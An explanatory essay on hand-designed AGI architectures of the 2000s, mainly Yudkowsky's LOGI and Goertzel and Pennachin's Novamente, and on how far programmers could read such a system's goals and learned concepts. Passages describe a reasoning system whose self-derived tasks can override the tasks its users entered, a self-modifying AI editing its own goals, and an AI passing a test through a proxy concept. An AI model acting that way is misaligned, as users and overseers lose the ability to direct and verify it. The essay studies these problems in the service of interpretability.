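# Hand-designed AGI architectures of the 2000s and the visibility of an AI's motives

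## What a hand-designed AGI architecture was

A hand-designed AGI architecture was a written plan for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and solve problems across many domains. The plan described the parts of the AI's mind, what each part did and how they interacted. "Hand-designed" means that engineers chose the parts and their functions instead of leaving the structure to evolution or training. A few researchers drew up such plans in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Two of the fullest are Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (LOGI) and Novamente, the software project that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin led from 2001. Nobody finished either system. The plans are still worth reading for people who think about AI safety, because a programmer who builds a machine's goals by hand should, on the face of it, be able to look them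 up afterwards.

Most AI researchers of the time worked on what Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess, diagnose diseases, drive cars or prove theorems, some of them extremely well. Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged these successes but doubted that combining them would produce general intelligence. They granted that work on isolated subproblems helps to some extent, but said that the best way to build one faculty by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind.

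Few people acted on that view. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, reported a rough estimate by Peter Voss, an independent AI theorist. Voss guessed that 80 percent of people in AI did not want to work on general intelligence, that journals and funders pushed 80 percent of the rest into other work, and that 80 percent of those still left were working from mistaken premises. Together, these guesses leave fewer than one AI researcher in a hundred, and Voss thought nearly all of them lacked the resources to carry out their ideas. These are an insider's guesses and favor his own group, but they show how small the group felt.

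### The people and their projects

Goertzel and a group of friends founded Webmind Inc. in 1997 to build what he called "real AI". At its peak the project employed 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. The company collapsed in late March 2001, when the market for technology start-ups fell. The following month, Goertzel estimated that the remaining team could complete a first version in 18 to 24 months if it had funding, and that the program should be able to rewrite its own source code within another couple of years.

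Goertzel and Pennachin, who had worked together on Webmind since 1998, started again with Novamente. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) dates Webmind from 1997 to 2001 and Novamente from 2001 to 2008, followed by OpenCog until 2021 and then its successor, OpenCog Hyperon. By the time a description of Novamente was published in 2007, Pennachin and Goertzel considered the design complete and the implementation about a quarter done. A start-up named Biomind was already using the partial code to analyse genetic and protein data. They expected to need one or two more years of engineering, then a period of teaching the system through interaction. In 2021 Goertzel wrote that nobody, himself included, had yet built a human-level AGI.

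Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In June 2001 the institute released Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design for a benevolent goal system. Goertzel endorsed it on the opening page as the "most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", so the two camps were on good terms. In April 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the LOGI draft on a mailing list as a chapter of a forthcoming book. The draft's theory is called deliberative general intelligence, or DGI.

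In 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin, who were editing that book, planned to call it "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published it as *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). In the preface the editors said they were naming a body of research that had so far had no name. The volume included both LOGI and the Novamente design. Its introduction placed DGI, the architecture LOGI describes, at the conceptual-design stage, and only a fraction of Novamente had been programmed. Most of what anyone can say about how visible their goals would have been therefore comes from plans, with very little running code to check them against.

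The other chapters show how many routes people were trying. Hugo de Garis proposed to evolve neural circuits and assemble them into a brain. Marcus Hutter began from the mathematics of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two projects stood closer to LOGI and Novamente:

- Pei Wang's NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a reasoning program built on a logic of Wang's own that attaches degrees of uncertainty to statements. He began it at Peking University in 1983, had several working prototypes by the time of the book, and served as Webmind's director of research along the way.
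- Peter Voss's a2i2 ran several learning methods on one shared network of artificial neurons. Voss aimed for the learning ability of a higher primate or a young child first and left language and formal logic for later.

### Written parts and learned knowledge

A hand-designed system could still be meant to acquire its own knowledge. Novamente and NARS both used logic, but their designers put much of their effort into the processes by which the system would form its own statements. Doug Lenat's well-known Cyc project, by contrast, employed a large group of trained staff from the mid-1980s to enter common-sense knowledge as statements in formal logic. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this kind of knowledge "just scratches the surface" of what a mind needs. They cared more about whether an AI gains its knowledge from experience or receives it from experts than about whether it uses logic. Voss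 argued similarly in Goertzel and Pennachin's volume that general intelligence should be measured by the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, so loading a large database is mostly wasted effort.

The engineers meant to write the machinery that does the learning. Yudkowsky explained the division between this machinery and what it learns with an example from the brain. Human genes carry a limited amount of information that wires up the hippocampus, a structure involved in forming memories, and the hippocampus then encodes the memories of a lifetime. Somebody could design the bounded wiring, but not the open-ended memories. A year later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) added that such a machine could begin as a set of crude subsystems that already fit together, "a complete but imbecilic mind", and grow from there, because a human designer can plan ahead.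 Evolution has no foresight and builds a complicated organ only if each step is immediately useful, so human intelligence arrived late, on top of systems that had evolved for other purposes.

A chess program shows how a designed component differs from a trained one. A programmer who wants the program to value a rook above a bishop can write a scoring rule that gives five points for a rook and three for a bishop, and anyone who opens the file can find those numbers. Or she can set up a neural network, which is a large array of numbers called weights, and let a training procedure adjust them over many games until the network wins more often. The trained network may give up a bishop for a rook just as readily, but its preference is spread across weights that nobody chose individually, and no single line gives the value of either piece.

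The designers of the early 2000s knew about neural networks. Yudkowsky classed them as standalone AI tools that people can train on a wide range of problems but that do not amount to a mind. Voss used them in his own system and criticised evolved programs most sharply. He argued that evolution optimises a program only for some measured score, so its products are "generally opaque". An engineered system could have documentation, separable modules and built-in debugging aids. Voss was arguing that such a system is easier to build, not that it is safer, although the argument could easily be extended to safety.

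### Goals, subgoals and Friendliness

A goal system is the part of an AI that represents the outcomes the AI is meant to bring about and uses them to select actions. In Yudkowsky's account, a mind has a picture of the world as it is and another of the world as desired, and it picks the actions it predicts will lead from the first to the second. Its actions therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its goals, and someone who knew only the goals could not predict them. His example is a mind that wants a wet sponge. If it believes that water wets sponges, it puts the sponge in water, and if it believes that fire does, it sets it on fire.

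Yudkowsky divided goals into supergoals and subgoals, and called the distinction one of the most important in the subject. A system values a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal. Opening the car door is a subgoal of getting into the car, which is a subgoal of driving to work. If the driver loses the keys, taking the train replaces all three. A change in the facts, or in the system's beliefs about them, can change the subgoals without changing the supergoal.

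Another example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. It could not search every line of play to the end of the game, so it scored positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features. The supergoal in chess is to win, and pieces have no value of their own, but the piece count is usually a good proxy for progress toward winning.

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendliness" for behaviour that benefits humans and does not harm them. He intended it as the content of the supergoal. The term describes how the AI acts, and he warned against assuming that it implies any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

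He wanted Friendliness in place early because he had a seed AI in mind. A seed AI is designed to understand and modify its own workings and to improve itself repeatedly, with each improvement helping it to make the next. Goertzel had the same ambition for Webmind. Self-modification would complicate any attempt to read a machine's goals, because the machine would be editing its own files along with the programmers.

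### Three ways to see a goal

"The programmer can see the AI's goals" can mean three things. Component visibility is knowing which part of a system holds its goals. Content visibility is being able to read what those goals currently are. Causal visibility is being able to tell that those goals alone drive the system's actions.

A simple thermostat program has all three. Yudkowsky described one that stores a target temperature of 73 degrees, looks the number up, and switches on the heating or the air conditioning to maintain it. Changing the number to 65 would make the house cooler. The stored target is the component and 73 is the content. The program has causal visibility because it is only a few lines long, and a reader can trace every way it might switch on the furnace and see that each involves a comparison with the target.

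Yudkowsky compared it with a second thermostat, which turns on the heat at 72 and the air conditioning at 74, with both figures fixed in the code. It keeps the house at the same temperature, but the number 73 may not appear anywhere in the program. A reader can still infer the target from what the code does. In AI terminology, the first program stores its target declaratively and the second stores it procedurally. Yudkowsky strongly favoured declarative storage, in large part because it lets a program reason about its own contents and change them. Declarative storage makes the target easier for people to inspect and edit, but it also makes the target easier for a self-modifying program to find and change.

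More complex programs can have some of the three kinds of visibility without the others. Suppose the target slot holds the word "comfortable" instead of a number, and the program has learned which temperatures count as comfortable by watching the occupants for months. The program still has component visibility, but its content visibility now depends on whether anyone can read what it has learned. The same would be true of nearly every goal of an AGI that forms its own concepts.

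Causal visibility can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a technician adds a frost guard, in a separate file, that turns on the heat whenever the house drops below 50 degrees. The owner sets the target to 45 and the display shows 45, but the house never gets that cold. To find out why, she has to read the program beyond the target. That is quick with thirty lines of code, but it would take longer with Novamente, in which Pennachin and Goertzel counted roughly two dozen cognitive processes.

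Wang described such a failure in his own system, NARS, which starts from the tasks its users enter and derives further tasks from them, using knowledge that it may later revise. In his chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, he wrote that the derived tasks can lose their connection with the original ones, and in the extreme case can grow strong enough to prevent the original ones from being fulfilled. He accepted this because he thought creative behaviour had the same source. A user of such a system would know which tasks she had entered, but could not tell from them what the system was now working on.

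## The parts engineers planned to write in LOGI and Novamente

How much of a designed mind programmers can read depends partly on how much of it they wrote. In both LOGI and Novamente, engineers planned to write less than the phrase "hand-designed" suggests. Most of the knowledge and some of the structure that would direct the system were to come later.

### The case against a single key to intelligence

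Yudkowsky began LOGI by arguing that no single principle explains intelligence. He called the search for one "physics envy". Physicists had explained many phenomena with a few equations, and he thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years hoping to do the same. One school said that minds work by deduction, another by induction, and another by running many simple units in parallel, and each expected everything else to follow from its principle.

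His alternative was a "supersystem", a set of specialised parts that depend on one another. He compared the parts to organs: an animal can't function without a heart, and he thought an AI likewise couldn't function as a mind without memory formation or a sensory system.

Yudkowsky had two kinds of evidence. One was the human brain, whose cortex anatomists divide into 52 areas per hemisphere. Natural selection does not favour simple and general principles, so he saw no reason to expect one underlying the brain. The other was the way AI researchers treated each other's work. Doug Lenat's EURISKO program used rules of thumb that could modify one another, and Yudkowsky considered its results significant even if somewhat exaggerated. Yet hardly anyone reused the method, apparently not even Lenat in his later Cyc project. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that researchers had treated EURISKO as a failed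 theory of intelligence rather than as a useful part. He also offered a more practical explanation, which may be enough by itself, that the source code was not open and the system was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon.

The brain's complexity doesn't prove that an AI must be complex too. Brains may be complicated because evolution assembled them piecemeal, and a designer might find something simpler. Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". He accepted that human designers would simplify nature's plan, but he wanted them to do it nervously. For example, a designer who left out face recognition as a human speciality might also limit an AI's other visual skills. Some evidence from brain injuries suggests that the same circuitry helps people acquire any very fine visual expertise.

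Large language models have since weakened Yudkowsky's case. They repeat one kind of network layer many times and learn mostly by predicting text, yet they have become far more general than a reader of LOGI would have expected from such a uniform design. His claim, however, was that a mind needs the right parts doing the right things, not just many parts, and he said his own list was probably incomplete.

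### The five levels of LOGI

Yudkowsky arranged the parts in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each is built from the one below. He thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level directly and leave out the levels below it.

Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with arithmetic. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers by applying a few rules to their bits. Suppose a research team does not know about bits and tries to build an adding machine by entering facts such as "two plus two is four". They would need eighteen billion billion entries. They might conclude that addition requires a vast store of common sense, when the problem was that they had ignored the bits. He admitted that the analogy does not prove that this kind of mistake caused AI's actual troubles.

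The **code** level consists of the source code and data structures that programmers would work on directly. Yudkowsky wanted them to use it almost entirely to build the next level up. They were not to write thoughts, knowledge or general problem-solving methods into it. A programmer ordinarily thinks a problem through and translates that thinking into a program that handles it. An AGI has to do the thinking itself, so Yudkowsky considered "knowing what not to program" the most important skill an AI developer could have.

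**Sensory modalities** are systems that turn raw input into successively more elaborate features, as human vision does with light. Yudkowsky thought programmers could write these by hand without making the system brittle. He advised against copying human vision, which is very complex, and suggested starting with simple virtual worlds. An early AI might have a modality for billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board, or program code, which is the hardest of the three.

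A modality should recognize that something is the same when its appearance changes. People see a chess pawn as the same pawn when it tilts, and a modality for code should likewise recognize that two different Fibonacci programs do the same task. Modalities also had to run in reverse, so that the system could produce mental images as well as take in sensations. Yudkowsky's design required this reverse machinery, though he acknowledged that neuroscientists at the time allowed for it in the brain but did not assert that it exists.

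The system would abstract **concepts** from experience registered by its modalities and store them for reuse. A concept can describe an image or change one. Yudkowsky illustrated this by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges, and inferred that something had selected the triangle's shape but ignored its colour, turned the flat figure into a solid one, and rounded the edges because sharp glass cuts people. He estimated that this took less than a second, and he could observe very little of it. He didn't offer the exercise as evidence, but it shows what he wanted concepts to do. A bare label reading "lightbulb" in a program can't do this because it has no internal structure.

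**Thoughts** are temporary arrangements of concepts that build or alter a mental image. The typical example is a sentence that someone says silently to herself. The engineers would write general processes, which Yudkowsky called "sequiturs", to suggest thoughts, and other processes to check whether those suggestions are worth pursuing. One sequitur might detect that an object in view fits a stored concept. The system would have to learn anything it knows about that object or concept.

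**Deliberation** is what sequences of thoughts accomplish, such as explaining, predicting, planning and designing.

### Why deliberation could not be a fixed procedure

Classical AI programs were often built around a planning procedure that started from a goal, looked for a belief about what would cause it, and made that cause a new subgoal. Yudkowsky kept this search, but only as one sequitur among several, because finding an action that leads to a goal doesn't establish that the action is desirable overall, and because people also find plans by starting from the actions available to them.

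Yudkowsky chose to build deliberation out of thoughts mainly because a train of thought can change direction without collapsing. If the system asks why an object is red and finds no explanation, it can note the puzzle and move on. In some formal logics, a single contradiction lets a program derive anything, but in his design a contradiction would draw the system's attention and start a search for the faulty belief.

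Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the paradox "This sentence is false". A deliberating AI would probably alternate a few times between judging the sentence true and judging it false. If it could also notice patterns in its own thoughts, it would then see that it was looping and could think about that. Without that ability, it might loop forever. He added that nobody would know whether the scheme worked until someone tried it.

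He did not expect deliberation to appear by itself once the lower levels were in place. He expected it to need its own design work, mostly on how thoughts behave, such as what holds the system's attention and how an open question attracts possible answers.

Yudkowsky objected to fixed tags that mark a statement as a "prediction" or a "counterfactual", and called their use "code abuse". He thought a statement should count as a prediction because it concerns something the system has not yet observed and because other beliefs support it. This would have made the system's plans harder to locate, because an inspector could not search the memory for a tag and would have to work out how each statement depended on the others.

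The AI's beliefs about itself would have been an unreliable guide to how it made decisions. Yudkowsky noted that a person can be very wrong about how her eyes detect edges and still see well. Likewise, an AI's decisions would come from its actual machinery even if it stored an inaccurate description of how it made them. He also expected that programmers might need to record the AI's thoughts and translate them into a form people could understand, because an early AI would not necessarily think in a human language.

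### Novamente's network of Atoms

Goertzel and Pennachin also wanted many methods in one system, but they borrowed more of them. They estimated that about two-thirds of Novamente came from existing approaches to narrow AI and that they had devised the rest. They planned for all the methods to work on the same store of knowledge at the same time and affect one another as they ran, rather than operate as separate programs that pass each other finished results.

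The store was a network of Atoms, which are either nodes or links. A node might represent a concept, something perceived or a small program. Links usually connect nodes, but they can also point to other links. In one of Goertzel and Pennachin's examples, an inheritance link from the "New York" node to the "megalopolis" node records that New York is a megalopolis. An associative link between "New York" and "immigration" records only that the two are related.

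Every Atom carries two bundles of numbers. Its truth value includes a probability and a measure of how much evidence the probability rests on, so the system can distinguish a well-tested 70 percent from a guess of 70 percent. Its attention value includes three quantities:

- importance, which determines how much processor time the Atom should get now;
- recent utility, which records how much the system has lately gained by working on it;
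- long-term importance, which estimates whether it is worth keeping in memory.

The truth values came from the tradition of logic in AI and the attention values from the tradition of neural networks.

A network like this is easier to read than the weights of a neural network. A programmer can open an Atom and see its type, its links and its numbers, but she may not be able to tell what it means. Goertzel noted in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, a later account of the design, that most Atoms have no English label because they stand for fragments of percepts, procedures or concepts. Textbook examples with names like "New York" and "megalopolis" are therefore clearer than most of a working system would have been.

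### The programs that would act on the network

In Novamente, pieces of software called MindAgents would do the thinking, taking brief turns working on the network in a circular queue. Goertzel and Pennachin limited their number because of their experience with Webmind, where every node was an independent program and even a moderately large system had millions. A comparable Novamente system would have hundreds, and this change made the software about a thousand times faster and reduced its memory use about a hundredfold.

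One group of agents carries out logical inference with probabilities. From "IBM is a US company" and "US companies have tax numbers", deduction concludes that IBM has a tax number. Another rule reverses a link by what is essentially Bayes' theorem:

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B)

If the system knows how often an A is a B, and how common each is, it can calculate how often a B is an A. Combining this reversal with deduction lets it make more speculative guesses. For example, if Widgco is a US company selling widgets in Mexico, and Jim runs a US company selling widgets in Mexico, the system may guess that Jim runs Widgco, but with less confidence than it would give a deduction. Another rule averages estimates from different sources, giving more weight to those with better support.

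Novamente allowed circular reasoning, which many logic programs forbid. Conclusions could feed back into their own premises until the truth values across the network roughly agreed. A programmer tracing one of the system's conclusions might therefore find no simple chain of steps back to the original evidence.

Another group of agents was to learn small programs by simulated evolution. Given a description of what a program should do, the system would generate candidates, keep the better ones, model what they had in common and generate more. Novamente would use this method to find patterns in data and to learn how to act. The method is very slow on large problems, so Goertzel and Pennachin planned to build big programs out of small ones the system had already learned. When they wrote the chapter, this component was only partly working, and they thought finishing and testing it might take another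 year.

A third kind of agent allocates attention. An Atom's importance fades unless something renews it. It rises when closely related Atoms become more important, and fades more slowly if work on the Atom has recently been productive. This produces a changing set of Atoms that get most of the processing, which the designers called a "moving bubble of attention".

Goertzel and Pennachin rejected the view that this is mere scheduling. The inference agents pick Atoms at random with odds proportional to their importance, so attention affects what the system concludes. Two copies of Novamente with identical statements and truth values but different attention values would think about different things and might well act differently. Someone who read only the statements would miss part of what drives the system.

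The chapter lists seven of these agents as existing and nine as planned. The existing ones included basic inference, clustering, concept formation and importance updating. The planned ones included an agent to learn procedures for satisfying goals and another to carry out coordinated actions. The Novamente of 2007 could therefore find patterns in data, but most of the machinery meant to turn goals into behaviour did not yet exist.

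### Maps

Goertzel and Pennachin expected much of the system's meaning to lie in "maps" rather than in single Atoms. A map is a set of Atoms that tend to become active together or in a regular sequence. The map for New York would include the New York node and many related nodes. When enough of a map becomes important, links pull in the rest. The map then stays active for a while and fades as the system stops learning anything new from it.

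The maps would form from the activity of the agents, without anyone writing them, and would then influence that activity whether or not anyone had identified them. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that one can find out which Atoms are in the system by printing the table of Atoms, but that to find out which maps are in it, one has to "do some advanced pattern recognition" on the whole network.

Maps for actions are even harder to read. A learned procedure may be spread over many nodes, and running those nodes in a certain order can have side effects throughout the system. The learning process may have selected the procedure partly for those side effects. A programmer could then read every instruction correctly and still not know what the procedure was for.

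The designers planned an agent that would scan the network for such patterns and create new Atoms to represent them. That would have made some maps easier to find. But the designers had not yet built the agent, and it would have produced more Atoms without English names.

One reason Goertzel and Pennachin were comfortable with all this was their belief that a mind is a set of patterns in a physical system. On this view, an AI's mind consists of the patterns its source code produces in memory and the processor as it runs, rather than the code itself. If they were right, a programmer reading the code could learn how the mind was produced but not what was in it.

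### What was written, learned and expected to emerge

Neither design was a fully scripted mind, as the division of labour in each makes clear.

| | LOGI | Novamente |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Code, sensory modalities, the processes that suggest and check thoughts, perhaps a few temporary starter concepts | Types of Atom, the agents and their formulas, elementary program functions, basic goals, the first control procedures, a little knowledge |
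| Learned | Concepts, beliefs and skills | Most knowledge, new concepts and procedures, better control procedures, additional goals |
| Formed as the system runs | Thoughts, and deliberation built from them | Maps, the large-scale organisation of the network, a model of itself |

Goertzel and Pennachin expected people to enter well under one percent of what Novamente would know, mainly to fill gaps. Yudkowsky allowed programmers to create some concepts to get the system started, but wanted the AI to replace them with its own as early as possible. He also warned that programming might not be most of the work, since much of the effort would go into leading the AI through experiences it could learn from.

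The two designs differed in how much they left to emergence. Yudkowsky distrusted it and insisted that each level needed its own design. Goertzel had more faith in it, despite an early failure. In 1994 he wrote Antimagicians, a program with very little built-in structure, hoping that the structures of a mind would develop through experience. When they did not, he turned to systems with more engineering in them.

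Even so, Novamente's designers left its highest levels to emerge. They hoped that general procedures would come to control more specialised ones, in a hierarchy that matched the way the system classified things. They also expected the system to form a "self", a rough picture of its own structure, actions and relationships. This picture would steer the system's behaviour, even though it would be only loosely tied to the facts because the system would have forgotten much of the evidence behind it.

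Similarly, people would write Novamente's first procedures for choosing which inferences to make and when. The system would then learn replacements for each kind of problem by interacting with its teachers. Goertzel and Pennachin said that software and mathematics alone could not create an AGI, and that a new Novamente would have only the "raw materials" of thought and, like an infant, would need an upbringing. Even a full description of the system at launch would have left out most of what would later guide it.

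### What the two teams built

Nobody appears to have implemented LOGI. Yudkowsky reported no program or experiment in the paper, and the billiards world and other training environments are proposals. The paper's claims about how such a mind would behave are therefore predictions. It also does not attempt a full treatment of the programming problems, which he estimated would alone make up at least a third of a complete plan for an AI.

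Novamente did run, as the engine of Biomind's data-analysis software. Goertzel and Pennachin described a test in which an early version of that software looked for patterns in gene activity. In one pattern, three genes were at low or moderately low levels, and what happened next to two others, SWI5 and ACE2, depended on how active SWI5 already was. If SWI5 was moderately high or high, both became more active. If it was extremely high, SWI5 declined while ACE2 still rose. In another case, the system combined several biological databases to identify genes associated with the regulation of a particular gene, then used that category in a rule it generated itself.

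These are real results, and the rules are readable, which many statistical models are not. Goertzel and Pennachin said that Novamente was considerably more effective here than decision trees and other standard methods, but they gave no scores in the chapter to show by how much. They also conceded that the work was closer to data mining than to AGI. Novamente ran on only one machine at a time, although they had designed it for many. Their prototype for understanding English sentences ran outside the main program.

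In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel described the next stage, in which an incomplete version of Novamente controlled a humanoid figure in AGISim, a simulated world similar to a video game. Its teachers were training it to play fetch and tag, to find objects and to recognise them by name, and it had succeeded at various simple learning tasks. It could not yet do the Easter egg hunt of the title, at least in the forms that require understanding other players.

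Goertzel's long-term aim was to build an artificial scientist. He hypothesised that science requires no mental machinery beyond what a child needs to hunt for eggs in a flexible, socially aware and reflective way. If so, a system that could hunt for eggs this way would need only more education to do science. A game of fetch could not test this, and Novamente did not get far enough to test it properly.

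In 2008 the work moved into OpenCog, an open-source project that took over parts of Novamente's code and many of its ideas. *Economic Attention Networks*, a 2009 conference paper by Ikle', Pitt and colleagues, described OpenCog as still experimental. People had used it for statistical analysis of language, probabilistic inference and controlling characters in online virtual worlds.

OpenCog kept the Atoms and the MindAgents but had a new method for allocating attention, modelled on an economy. Each Atom has a balance of short-term importance, which changes in every cycle:

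new balance = old balance − rent + wages

An Atom earns wages when other agents find it useful. It pays rent once its balance exceeds a twentieth of the recent maximum, and the rent rises with the balance. Atoms also pass some of their importance to others that have often been important at the same time. The total currency normally stays fixed, so one Atom can gain only if others lose. Long-term importance works the same way with a separate currency, and the system forgets a fixed percentage of links, choosing those with the least long-term importance.

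Ikle' and colleagues proved that, for suitable settings, this process settles into a stable state, which a network needs to recall a stored pattern from a noisy cue. They also reported that denser networks could store more memories, but left their detailed experimental results for a later paper. The proof covers one component used as a memory. It does not cover how attention would behave while inference, program learning and goals were all affecting it at once, an interaction they called a subtle issue.

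When Hyperon succeeded OpenCog in 2021, Goertzel and his colleagues had spent 24 years on Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog. In 2007 they had expected to need one or two years of engineering, but fourteen years later they were starting on a new version of the software.

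## How the systems would form their own concepts

A reader can learn an AI's goal from an instruction such as "do not harm humans" only if she knows what the AI counts as harm and as a human. LOGI and Novamente were both designed to learn most of their concepts, so a programmer who wanted to understand a goal would have had to understand the learned concepts in it. How hard that would have been depends on how each system was designed to form and store its concepts.

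### From experience to a concept in LOGI

In Yudkowsky's design, a concept begins with experiences that have something in common. His example is a game in which the AI looks for the keys to a lock by picking objects from a large collection. Red objects open the lock, but nobody tells the AI this. After some failures and successes, it has a record of which objects worked.

A background process checks whether the successful keys share any feature more closely than the objects in general do, and finds that their colours are similar. A check that uses little computing power first flags the possible similarity, and a more careful one then measures how tight the cluster is. The discovery interrupts whatever the AI was thinking about. Yudkowsky expected this constant scanning to use a lot of computing power, perhaps a major share of the total, but he thought a mind needed it to notice things it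 was not looking for.

The AI then creates a concept kernel, the stored pattern that recognises instances of the concept. For "red" the kernel could be very small:

kernel = (feature: colour; centre: a point in colour space; spread: a standard deviation around that point)

An object whose colour lies near the centre is a good example of red, and one further out is a doubtful example, so the concept has a typical case and a fuzzy edge, like human concepts.

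The same kernel also has to work in reverse, so that the AI can imagine red things. In the simplest case, the AI loads the central colour into the part of its sensory system that controls colour. Yudkowsky used the example of a red lemon to show why this is hard. Someone who pictures a red lemon keeps the lemon's texture, curve and edges, but a program that paints every point the same red produces a flat, lemon-shaped patch.

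He thought a neural network could easily learn to recognise red, because a trainer can show it labelled examples. He saw no equally obvious way to train it to imagine red. If the trainer used the recogniser to score each picture for redness, the flat patch would probably score higher than the lemon. He therefore wanted a special format for kernels. It had to recognise instances, alter images, combine with other concepts and be simple enough for the AI to derive from experience. He suspected that these difficulties multiply when a designer has to solve them together.

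Yudkowsky did not claim to have found such a format. He described the colour cluster more fully than any other kernel, but he called clustering on one feature "definitely not a complete conceptual system". Such clustering would miss any concept that depends on how two features vary together, such as "taller than it is wide". He expected a good design to use several methods of forming concepts.

### The red and gigantic billiard balls

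Yudkowsky's main example of a learned belief comes from an AI that perceives a simulated world of billiard balls. The AI forms the concept "red" from a cluster of colours and "gigantic" from a cluster of sizes, then generalises from experience that all red balls are gigantic.

Storing that sentence would not be enough for Yudkowsky to say that the AI believes it. He described what else should happen:

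- When the AI imagines a red ball, it has to imagine one in the gigantic size range.
- If it learns that a ball is red before it perceives the size, it should expect the ball to be gigantic.
- If the ball then turns out to be small, the AI should register a conflict and trace it back to the belief.
- If the AI has doubts about the belief, it should have the same doubts about any conclusion it draws from it.

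Programmers could have checked some of these by experiment, for instance by showing the AI a small red ball and watching for the conflict. No billiards AI existed, so nobody ran the experiment.

Colour and size are easy cases, since the programmers would have built the AI's ability to sense both. Yudkowsky also worked through a harder concept, "five", for an AI with no built-in ability to count. This AI recalls a stored group of five objects and pairs each one with an object in the new group. If nothing is left over in either group, the new group also has five. The AI must already have learned that objects do not vanish and that one peg cannot fill two holes. It can then vary parts of the procedure to form other concepts. For example, if it requires something to be left over in the new group, it has the concept "more than five".

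A programmer could write a counting routine in a few minutes. Yudkowsky objected that such a routine would count billiard balls but not groups of balls, or the AI's own thoughts, unless the programmer had provided for them. He called this "opacity", meaning that the AI cannot take apart and modify what a programmer has put into it. Someone inspecting an AI worries instead that people cannot take apart what the AI has made. Yudkowsky designed his concepts so that the AI could take them apart and modify them, and any help they gave an inspector would have been a by-product.

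He did see that an AI could learn the wrong concept without anyone noticing. Suppose it is learning "five" by touching the button next to whichever of four groups contains five balls. Ten correct choices in a row count as success. Even with only two options, an AI choosing at random would succeed only once in 1,024 attempts. But if the AI takes about the same time to process each ball, it could pass by learning "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" instead of "five".

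Yudkowsky gave a real example of this. Psychologists took an experiment as evidence that infants can tell small numbers apart, until a later study showed that the infants were responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. He suggested designing the AI's tasks so that "five" is the simplest correct answer. That would help only against wrong concepts the programmers had thought of.

### How Novamente would create concepts

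Goertzel and Pennachin gave Novamente several ways to create a concept. A category normally has its own ConceptNode, a type of Atom. The clustering agent uses the links that record how similar existing nodes are to divide the network into groups, then creates a new node for each group so that the inference agents can reason about it as a unit. A separate agent creates speculative concepts that might prove interesting.

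In the design's general theory, new concepts come from old ones. Goertzel (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition*, described thinking as an alternation between combining and explaining. The system joins items it already has, simplifies the results and keeps the most promising. It then works backwards and looks for simple combinations that would have produced what it now has. These explanations are new items too, and go into the next round. He wrote the cycle as

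S(t+1) = B(F(S(t) + I(t)))

where S(t) is part of the system's knowledge at time t, I(t) is what arrives from outside, F is the combining step and B is the explaining step. The formula is very general and leaves open how F and B work. It does suggest why concepts might become hard to read, because after many rounds a concept could rest on several layers of earlier ones that also have no names.

Inference changes concepts by adding links. If the system infers that members of one category probably belong to another, it adds an inheritance link between the two categories on its own. Another agent evolves small programs that predict which items belong to an existing category. Such a program can give an explicit rule to a category that began as only a cluster of items.

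In pattern mining, the system searches data for combinations that are short to describe and occur often and clearly. Goertzel and Pennachin planned to use a fast statistical method to find frequent combinations in databases too large to load. The system would then use inference to estimate how likely a pattern was to be real, partly by comparing it with similar patterns in other datasets.

Novamente formed a concept that a reader can examine, a category of genes that it built from biological databases and used in a rule of its own. The published example labels this category "C", and a gene belongs to C if it has an associative link to the regulation of the gene CUP1. The rule predicts that if the gene FKH2 is moderately low, the gene MCM1 is low, and the genes in C are low or moderately low, then at the next time step FKH2 and the genes in C will rise while MCM1 stays the same.

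A biologist can understand C even though its name means nothing, because its links lead to genes that biologists have named. People chose the word "low", but the system adjusted what counts as low to fit each dataset, so a reader would have to look up the numbers to know what it means.

Other concepts would have had no node of their own and would have existed as maps, patterns in which many Atoms become active together. Goertzel and Pennachin expected some ConceptNodes to stand for whole concepts and others to be only parts of a map. If one map's concept were a subcategory of another's, that fact would be spread over many links between the maps' members. Goertzel and Pennachin considered single Atoms more precise and reliable, but thought maps better suited to some kinds of learning.

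### McDermott's naming problem

The AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned in 1976 against trusting the names in a program. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, ridiculed three bad habits in AI research. Ireson-Paine notes, in a summary with the same title, that McDermott admitted to having them himself.

One of these habits was giving parts of a program impressive names. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), drawing on the researcher Melanie Mitchell, gives McDermott's examples as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understands something. The same applies to a data structure called GOAL. Yudkowsky likewise held that a representation should be called a goal only if it affects what the AI decides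 and does.

McDermott's test also applies to concepts. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats McDermott's example of a program that stores the statement that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott wrote that the statement "looks much more dubious" if someone renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. Yudkowsky added that if someone replaced all the names, nobody could tell whether the statement was about happiness, apples or hamburgers, and the program could not restore the original names.

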